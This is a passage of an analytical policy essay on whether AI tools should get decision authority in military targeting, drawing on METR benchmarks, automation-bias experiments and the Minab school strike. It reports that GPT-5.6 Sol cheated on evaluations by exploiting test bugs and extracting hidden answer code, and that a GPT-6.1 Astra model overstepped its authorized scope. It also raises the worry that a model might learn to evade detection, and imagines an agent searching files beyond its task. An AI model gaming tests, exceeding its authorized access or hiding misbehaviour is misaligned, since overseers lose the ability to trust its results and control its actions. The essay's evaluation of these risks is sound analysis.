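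Those two results depend on METR's assumed curve, so they should not be treated as measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that curve, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model that falls short of 99.9 percent reliability on half-hour tasks may well fall short on two-minute tasks too, so splitting work into smaller pieces may not help as much as the formula implies.

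An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model several times and comparing its answers can expose the mixed cases. This helps much less with tasks the model always gets wrong, because the wrong answers may agree.

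### How firm the scores are

The figures for long tasks are based on little data. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein has also stressed that the estimate is noisy.

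METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is reliable enough for forecasting AI progress, but Premise 3 depends on the level a tool has reached, which METR can measure least well.

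METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a stranger problem. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
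|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of them. The range is so wide because the highest figure counts every attempt that got the result, even by forbidden means. A commander who delegates a task needs the lowest figure, which counts only attempts that got the result by permitted means.

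In November 2026 METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Progress is still exponential on some tasks that a computer can check, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on that design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being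 useful.

### Real work is harder than test tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion of success, and staff officers seldom get tasks like that. Records from inside AI companies are better evidence of how the tools perform on ordinary, messy work, and in late 2026 those records still show many failures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring model training to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved,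 according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise may therefore overstate or understate how much the models improved.

Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, used such company data to estimate horizons for real work. He gets 80 percent success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. METR's horizons run to hours partly because its human testers start with no knowledge of a project and can take up to ten times as long as an expert who works on it every day. But Naam finds a larger gap than that. The horizons that a general index of AI capability would predict are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

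Employers outside the AI companies can run the same kind of trial. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the recent Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A draft that falls short can still save Epoch or an army hours of work, but someone has to find out where it falls short.

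### How errors compound

A tool that works through many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is about 82 percent (0.99^20).

| Reliability of each step | All of 5 steps succeed | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
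| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For a 20-step process to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95 percent of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 attempts.

Two features of real processes change these numbers. Steps often fail together, because they share a cause. If the software places a launcher in the wrong village, then the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm and the flight path will all be wrong for the same reason. Shared causes make a flawless run more likely than the table suggests, but they also mean that the later steps can't serve as independent checks on the earlier ones. Corrections along the way help more. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, a step that fails 1 percent of the time passes on an error only 0.1 percent of the time, and the 20-step process succeeds 98 percent of the time instead of 82. Good coding agents gain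 a lot from this. They run the program, see that it crashes and repair it. (METR's horizons already include that benefit, because its scoring looks at the finished task.)

Errors also add up across cases. At the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that army leaders hope for, a tool that was right 99 percent of the time would make ten wrong decisions an hour, and one that was right 99.9 percent of the time would make one. Whether an armed force can accept that depends on the kind of error, because it may get another chance at a target it wrongly dismissed, but it can't undo a strike that killed a family in the wrong house.

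### Why success at code need not carry over

Programming suits language models unusually well because a computer can run the code and test the result, and an agent can try again after a failure with almost no loss. Automatic testing also helps AI companies train the models, since reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and works best where a machine can check success. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Rapid progress in coding is therefore weak evidence of equal progress in judging targets.

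In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than real ones. A computer can score every task, and none involves other agents, as partners or opponents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, since a model that can do 12-hour programming tasks can plainly do something valuable. But the difficulties missing from these tasks are common in war.

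The crew of a missile launcher that a drone films at night has every reason to deceive the software. If they learn which features the detection model responds to, they can build decoys with those features, and a decoy that fools one copy of the model will probably fool all the others. If the records are out of date, a tool can match a building perfectly to its database entry and still be wrong. And if a strike hits a bus, fixing the software afterwards won't undo it.

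The problem is worse when targets are rare. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass under the drones, 10 of them are launchers, and the software classifies 99 percent of both launchers and other vehicles correctly. It will flag about 10 launchers and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless vehicles, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven is a launcher. In a test set where half of the vehicles were launchers, 99 in every 100 flagged vehicles would be launchers. Software with the same score can therefore be excellent or dangerous, depending on how rare launchers are. It still helps an analyst, who can check about 110 flagged vehicles instead of 10,000, but a commander who fired at every flagged vehicle would be attacking about 100 harmless ones.

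Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that the usual tests of factual recall, reasoning and coding are a poor guide to military planning, where there is rarely one correct answer. He ran 90 simulated crises with three models that scored well on such tests at the time, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three sometimes chose civilian objects as targets, which breaches the law of war. LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 did so 0.90 times. These are older, off-the-shelf models in an artificial setting, so the rates don't carry over to the tools now in use. But the experiment shows how an armed force could directly measure the behaviour it cares about instead of inferring it from a coding score.

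METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did find similar exponential trends in fields beyond programming, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer software. But the time horizons themselves differed between fields, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon two orders of magnitude shorter than 16 hours would be about ten minutes.

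### Faults that look like good work

A program that runs but returns a wrong answer is more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash shows that something is wrong. Suppose an officer asks an AI agent to write a program that merges two lists of radar contacts from the Gulf, one in Iranian local time and the other in Greenwich time. If the agent overlooks the difference, the program still runs and draws a map, but half of the contacts on it are off by three and a half hours. The program will pass a test that checks only whether it produces a map.

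METR found that the measured performance of AI agents dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Work can evidently pass a test and still fall short of what a person needs. This supports the Pentagon's rule of treating AI-generated code as unverified input, and it suggests that reviewers should compare a program's results with known cases as well as check that it runs.

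Language models also invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, where leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better. Tools that look up answers in a database should also do better than models that rely on memory. Still, questions about things that don't exist often come up in intelligence work. An analyst may ask which unit occupies a compound when nobody has recorded one, and the correct answer is that there is no record. An invented battalion with a plausible number would be worse than no answer, especially if the tool also gave precise coordinates.

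### Staying within authorized scope

An accurate tool can still do things nobody authorized. An agent ordered to rank targets in one district might produce an excellent ranking, but search another command's files for better data or change a setting that slows it down along the way. A mediocre tool may never exceed its instructions, so accuracy scores can't establish that a tool stays within its limits. Greater skill can make the problem worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways around an obstacle.

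GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is the best-documented example. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to deceive or get round restrictions. METR took some comfort from the misbehaviour being overt and from OpenAI having caught and reported it. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to evade detection. An army would therefore find a clean test record hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour.

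In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. The new version number does not indicate whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

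Any grant of decision authority comes with limits, such as a district, a class of target or a period of hours. If a tool doesn't reliably stay within limits, nobody can restrict its authority to one district. Armed forces can reduce the danger by withholding access from an agent, such as the password for the network that carries strike orders. This is safer than writing the limit into the agent's instructions, and METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But an agent on rung 4 or 5 needs access to act at all, so this protection is weakest for the agents with the most authority.

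### What proponents reply

Advocates of the tools rightly object that perfection is the wrong standard, because people make mistakes too. In one trial of the Air Force's planning experiments, the software had error rates close to human ones, and in the next, the best software produced far more viable plans than the participants did. If a tool does a job better than the staff who do it now, refusing to use it leads to more deaths.

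The comparison supports using the tool, but not removing the officer. Suppose an officer working alone chooses wrongly in 15 cases out of 100 and the tool in 5. The officer then reviews the tool's choices, catches 2 of its 5 errors and mistakenly holds up 3 good choices. The tool alone produces 5 wrong strikes, whereas the two together produce 3 wrong strikes and 3 delays. Review can therefore reduce wrong strikes even when the officer is less accurate than the tool, because the officer can see some of the tool's errors. Proponents of decision authority have to show that the tool does better alone than with a reviewer, even after counting the delays. The experiments haven't tested that. A single model used in every headquarters can also make the same mistake everywhere on the same day, whereas human errors vary from one officer to the next.

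Another reply is that models improve so quickly that any list of faults will soon be out of date. This reply has considerable merit. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and METR's horizons have recently doubled about every four months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99.9% horizon really were one minute today, doubling every four months would bring it to about an hour in two years. Naam grants that seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap, but he finds that success on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

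But a commander can learn little about today's version from a forecast about 2028, which is a reason to test the tools again that year. New versions also don't improve at everything. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Each release therefore needs its own tests, and METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to run its suite, which a computer can score. The Pentagon's deadline for fielding new models is 30 days, so testers would have to fit any evaluation of military judgment, which nobody can score automatically, into the remaining time.

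The most persuasive reply is that AI makes fewer errors when its data is checked and its task is narrow. OpenAI's agents did three times as well at monitoring training runs as at their worst kind of work, and the 97 percent score in the Air Force's third experiment depended on careful data preparation. A tool that only matches weapons to confirmed targets, using a current inventory and a weather feed, may become more reliable than a general assistant ever will. An armed force could measure the tool's reliability at that one task, although proving a very low error rate takes a very large number of trials.

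For such steps, premise 3 may well be true already. But it stays true only while the inventory is current, the weather feed works and the targets have been confirmed. The tool may not be able to detect when one of these conditions fails. If the weather feed stops updating after a clear day, the software will keep assigning infrared weapons just as quickly to targets that are now under cloud.

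## Human approval under time pressure

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be safe to use if somebody catches its mistakes. Premise 4 is that the delay from such review now does more harm than the mistakes it catches would. How much harm review prevents depends on how well people check a machine's suggestions, especially when they have little time.

### Experiments on automation bias

People with automation bias make errors of commission and omission. Suppose the software ranks a parked lorry as the top target, although a thermal image shows that its engine is cold. An officer who sees the image and approves the strike anyway commits an error of commission. An officer who never opens the image, assuming the software would have flagged anything odd, commits an error of omission. Omissions are harder to detect afterwards because a log of what officers did doesn't show skipped checks.

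Some people make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine's advice even when it is good, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also varied with the difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

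These participants were members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently. But armed forces should worry most about people who know a little about AI. GenAI.mil reached 1.5 million daily users within about six months, and presumably most of them fall into this group.

Horowitz and Kahn were not mainly studying haste. For that, the most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice made their estimates more accurate on average. It also led them to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times, whereas it led them to correct a mistake only 29 times. (Both results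 can hold because the experiment measured accuracy as distance from the true percentage, so many small improvements can outweigh a few large mistakes.)

Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on accuracy overall. But when the experts gave up a correct judgment for bad advice, they ended up about 28 points further from the truth on average under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Under time pressure, they also moved further towards the advice, from an average of 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the machine's. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 38 such cases.

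A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), looked at how far the advice was from the expert's own first estimate. Experts gave more weight to advice close to their own estimate. Under time pressure this tendency seemed to weaken, while their average dependence on the advice rose significantly. That helps when the machine is right and the expert is stubborn. But when the machine is badly wrong, the main sign of the error is a large gap between its answer and the expert's, and people in a hurry seem to pay less attention to that gap.

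*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent pathology study, again found that reliance on the AI rose under time pressure, but automation bias didn't appear to be the main bias. Participants' accuracy declined markedly when they were rushed and had no AI, and the decline was less evident when they had it. A hurried person with a good tool may well do better than a hurried person alone. That is an argument for giving staff the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool would do better without them.

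The three pathology papers use such similar designs and measures that they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. An estimate of tumour cells is also easier to review than a target, because the expert can see all the relevant evidence in the image. An officer reviewing a target depends on records that other people made.

When people see AI advice also affects how they use it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), online participants made a series of decisions in a 20-minute shift. Some got no AI advice, some saw it from the start, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got a mixture. Half of each group had a timer on the screen. The people who saw the advice from the start were faster than those who saw it afterwards, but they more often followed it when it was wrong. This happened with and without the timer,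 and average accuracy was about the same either way.

That last result could mislead a commander whose headquarters tracks only speed and average accuracy, because showing the advice first would look like an improvement with no drawback. Reviewers would catch fewer of the machine's mistakes, but the average would hide this because the machine's good advice makes up for it in other cases. Someone who wants a reviewer mainly as protection against the machine's mistakes should prefer to show the advice later, even though that is slower. Targeting software normally shows it first, since the officer starts from a list that the software has already ranked.

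### How long a reviewer has

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff could spend longer than that reviewing each target, because they can review many at once and did most of the reviewing before the strikes began. According to The New Indian Express, the military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

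The time available for each target is the number of reviewers times the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets. The table assumes 1,000 targets and, for illustration, three 12-hour working days.

| People reviewing in parallel | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 10 | 21 minutes 36 seconds |
| 50 | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The calculation applies to each kind of reviewer separately. If every target needs a lawyer's opinion, fifty imagery specialists can't make up for having only one lawyer. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that before the war the Pentagon cut CENTCOM's team for preventing harm to civilians from ten people to one. On the assumptions in the table, the old team could have spent more than 20 minutes on each target, and the one remaining member about two.

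Sensible reviewers spend more time on some targets than on others. They might give ten seconds to a radar station in the desert and an hour to a building in a town. That makes an average of two minutes less alarming than it sounds, as long as the reviewers can tell which targets need the hour. But they rely on database records to decide, so a school wrongly listed as a naval facility would get ten seconds.

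How long a check takes also depends on what information the reviewer already has. Two minutes may be enough to notice a playground in a recent satellite image that is already on the screen, but 20 minutes won't help a reviewer who has to request the image from another agency and wait until the next day.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. According to the Los Angeles Times, no other American targeting error this century has killed so many children. There is no final death toll, but Iranian state media put it at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

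The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and said they could share only limited information. Their account may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the documents, and people inside an institution often disagree about who was at fault.

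The error began years earlier. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls stood between the school and the base, and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, but the main American intelligence database still classified the site as an IRGC facility.

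At least one analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, which supplies targeting information. The site's classification therefore stayed wrong, and an officer who looked up the site seven years later would have found the old entry. A faster analysis tool could have helped only if someone had first connected it to the system that held the remarks.

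The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that, according to the New York Times, targeting staff relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which shows the pitch and the painted walls, because an image from 2019 should show them too. The staff's imagery may have been older than that, or it may not have been detailed enough to reveal the building's use.

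In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault on Iran, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse its military before it could respond. The IRGC's naval division, which patrols the Strait of Hormuz, was high on CENTCOM's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how the targets matched an operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

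This is consistent with General Caine's statement that months or years of planning had gone into the campaign, because a site can be on a target list for years while the final check that it still belongs there takes minutes. Long planning may even have made the error harder to see, because the people who finalized the list had reason to think somebody else had verified the entries they inherited.

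The target then went through the usual review. According to American military doctrine and current and former officials, this review has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. People reviewed the strike and approved it because they all believed the same false record.

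No Pentagon specialist in mitigating civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, partly because few remained and partly because the military decided not to involve them in the planning. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that did this work, and several teams together lost about 90 percent of their staff. Review by these specialists was not mandatory, but it had become routine. It would have included mapping the surrounding civilian sites and assessing whether civilians were present. It is unclear whether that would have raised doubts about this target.

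According to the officials, some CENTCOM staff also relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to believe the software does something different from what the contract says.

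If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by assuming the data were sound because the software gave no warning, when it may never have checked them. Palantir added such a check only after the strike, which suggests that Maven didn't have an adequate one in February. Palantir's denial could then be true, but the misunderstanding would still have been dangerous, because some government staff relied on the software to check the data when Palantir had left that to the government.

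### What is still unknown about AI's part

The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. The reporting doesn't rule out an important role for AI either. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and "recommended" could mean that a model ranked the site highly or only that the site passed a filter for IRGC naval facilities. CENTCOM reportedly used Claude through Maven to help prioritize targets that day, but no public evidence shows whether a language model handled the Minab entry. It is also not known how long anyone looked at the target or whether they saw a recent image of it.

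The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This could be compatible with Bloomberg's account, since people would more readily believe that a commander was in a building they already thought belonged to the IRGC. But a report about a commander's whereabouts is usually recent. If the mission is right, somebody had probably considered the building shortly before the strike and still had not noticed that it was a school. The old database entry would then be a less complete explanation.

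The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the intended point of impact was the school building, not the base next door. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets. In the mission's view, the failure to do so "went beyond negligence" because the United States knew of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. Because the Pentagon's file is secret, the mission's conclusions about what American officers knew are less secure than those about the building.

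The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike could settle much of this. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers later told Pentagon staff they intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision on timing. By early December the Pentagon had not released it. CNN also reported that the military delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

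The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December. A weakness of the House clause is that the 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon maintains that it is ongoing.

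Even without the report, we can say that time pressure probably removed several of the last chances to correct an old error. It did not create the error, because the classification was wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was rushing to prepare an attack. People can also misidentify a target without a fast targeting system. In August 2021, years before Maven became central to American operations, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. But the school was visible from space, an analyst had noticed changes, and a routine review would have examined the site for civilians. With more time, somebody would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

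More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones, and five people review it, each able to catch half the errors alone. If they check in different ways, so that their failures are independent, an average of about 0.6 wrong targets remain (20 × 0.5^5). If all five consult the same database entry and the same old picture, the last four may find nothing that the first missed, leaving ten wrong targets on a list with the same five approvals. Each approval may also make the next reviewer more confident, so a weak review can do harm beyond wasting time.

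A long chain of human approvals failed to stop the Minab strike. Advocates of automation could cite this as evidence for premise 4, and it is a fair criticism of those approvals. But software working alone from the same record would also have nominated the school, and there would have been no person involved who might have checked a recent image.

### When it pays to drop the reviewer

The inequality for premise 4 is easier to test when it uses error rates that an armed force can measure. Let *e*₀ be the error rate without review and *e*₁ the error rate with it. As before, *H* is the harm from one error and *D* the cost of one review's delay. Dropping review pays only if

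*D* > (*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H*

Suppose that 2 percent of a tool's targets are wrong, and that careful review cuts this to 1 percent and hurried review to 1.9 percent. (These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones for targeting in war.) Careful review is then worth doing if its delay does less than a hundredth of the harm of a wrong strike, and hurried review only if its delay does less than a thousandth.

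A hurried review causes less delay than a careful one, so a fair comparison should include the harm from delay. The last two columns assume that a careful review takes five minutes, a hurried one takes one minute, and every minute of delay to a target does the same harm. They show the combined harm from wrong strikes and delay for 1,000 targets, in units of *H*.

| Review | Wrong strikes | Total cost if a minute costs *H*/2,000 | Total cost if a minute costs *H*/200 |
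|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hurried | 19 | 19.5 | 24 |
| Careful | 10 | 12.5 | 35 |

Careful review is best by a wide margin when delay does little harm, but having no review is best when delay does a lot of harm. With these numbers, hurried review is never the best choice, however harmful each minute of delay is, because five minutes of careful review prevent ten times as many errors as one minute of hurried review. This would change if careful review took longer. At 20 minutes, its total in the middle column would rise to 20, and hurried review would narrowly be best with 19.5.

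Suppose that an armed force has only ever done hurried reviews. Its records show that for every 1,000 strikes, reviewers stop one wrong strike and delay all the others, so an adviser proposes removing them. The adviser's figures are correct, and the advice is also correct if each minute of delay does *H*/200 of harm. But if each minute does *H*/2,000, removing the reviewers would raise the total harm slightly, from 19.5 to 20, while giving them four more minutes per target would lower it to 12.5. The force can't learn this from its records, because they contain no careful reviews. To choose between removing the reviewers and giving them more time, it has to review at least a sample of targets carefully and compare the results.

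The choice also depends on how much harm a delay would do, which varies greatly between targets. A launcher that is about to fire may kill people if the strike comes five minutes late, while a building that has stood in the same place for ten years will still be there tomorrow. The planners of the Iran campaign had a serious reason for haste even with fixed targets, because they wanted to hit Iran's forces before those forces could disperse or respond, and a target left out of the first wave might have been harder to destroy later. But CENTCOM could have limited that risk to one building in Minab by striking the other targets on schedule and leaving that one for the next day, while an analyst looked for a newer picture of it.

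*H* also varies, from a wasted missile when the target is an empty warehouse to more than a hundred dead children when it is a full school. Reviewers who mostly catch the most harmful errors prevent more harm than a count of errors implies. But reviewers who fix wrong coordinates and fail to notice that a target is a school may halve the error rate and barely reduce the harm. An armed force that applies the test should therefore weight errors by their consequences, which makes the test harder to carry out because the worst errors are rare.

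An advocate of speed could object that the test covers one target at a time, while hesitation over many targets might prolong a war and kill more people than all the mistaken strikes together. If so, those deaths belong in *D*, and *D* could be large. But someone has to estimate *D* rather than assume it, and the estimate must cover only the delay that review adds. If the aircraft won't be ready for six hours, a five-minute check during that time adds no delay, and *D* is zero.

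### Using the saved time for checks

Faster analysis doesn't have to create time pressure. If software cuts the preparation of a target list from hours to minutes, a commander can use the time saved to nominate more targets, strike earlier, or check the targets already on the list. Only the first two leave reviewers as rushed as before. Because the administration demanded a very large first day of strikes, much of the time Maven saved in the last days before the Iran campaign went to nominating more targets.

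Machines can also do part of the checking. After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target," according to a person familiar with the matter. They also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such software could, for example, compare the date a site was classified with the date of the latest image, or flag new walls that have appeared since an analyst last confirmed the entry. At ten seconds per target, a program could check 1,000 targets in under three hours, and much faster if it checked several at once.

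The person familiar with the matter said that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, according to the Los Angeles Times. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the source is anonymous and there are no published figures for how many faults the software misses or how many false alarms it raises. If it flagged 400 targets out of 1,000, hurried staff would soon learn to dismiss the flags. The software also can only find notes in databases it can search, so it would have missed the analyst's remarks from 2019 unless engineers had also linked the databases.

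The new check could also encourage the same mistake that some CENTCOM staff seem to have made in February, since they would now have a good reason to expect Maven to warn them about stale data. Suppose 20 targets on a list are wrong, staff who look for themselves catch half of them, and the software catches 60 percent of the errors it examines. Before Palantir added the check, ten wrong targets would have remained. With the check, four remain if staff and software check independently, and eight remain if the staff stop looking because they rely on the software. But if the software caught only 40 percent and the staff stopped looking, 12 would remain, two more than before the check was added.

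One precaution is to let people judge before they see the machine's answer, as in the experiment on the timing of AI advice. An imagery specialist could write down what a recent, unlabelled picture of a site appears to show, and only then learn that the database lists an IRGC facility. A specialist who was shown a football pitch and painted walls in this way might well have answered "school". This takes longer than confirming a label, so a headquarters might reserve it for targets in towns or for entries more than a year old, where the label is most likely to be wrong.

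Giving software the power to hold up a strike is much less risky than giving it the power to order one. A re-review program could suspend any target whose records conflict until an officer had looked at it. The software would do this without anyone's consent, and a mistake would delay a strike and take up some of an officer's time. When a target can wait, that delay does little harm, so this is a reasonable way to use a fast but imperfect tool. It also gives the officer a specific reason to look again.

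## Air defence, where machines already decide

Decades ago, armed forces gave software the power to fire on incoming missiles. The argument from speed is strongest in air defence, because a delay of a few seconds can mean the loss of a ship and its crew. Air defence also has a long enough record to show how such authority goes wrong.

### Why a person can be too slow

Suppose a warship's radar first detects a missile 24 km away, as it comes over the horizon at 300 metres per second. The ship's interceptors fly at 900 metres per second and can't hit anything closer than 6 km. The missile reaches that limit after 60 seconds, and an interceptor needs about 7 seconds to get there, so the crew has to fire within 53 seconds of detection. If the crew wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, the first may have to reach the missile 12 km away, which means firing within 27 seconds. If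 the missile were three times as fast, the crew would have to fire the first shot as soon as the radar detected it.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why practice alone can't solve the problem. Asking another ship's crew what they see and getting an answer might take ten seconds. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together, one officer has less than three seconds for each.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on certifying AI weapons, lists systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. They include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence; Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles; and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system.

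John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the launch (rung 3). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (rung 4). Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly.

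People still make decisions in automatic mode, but they make most of them earlier. Officers choose when to switch the mode on, what to defend and which launchers are ready to fire. The software then classifies objects as threats using criteria that engineers set in advance, when they had time to think.

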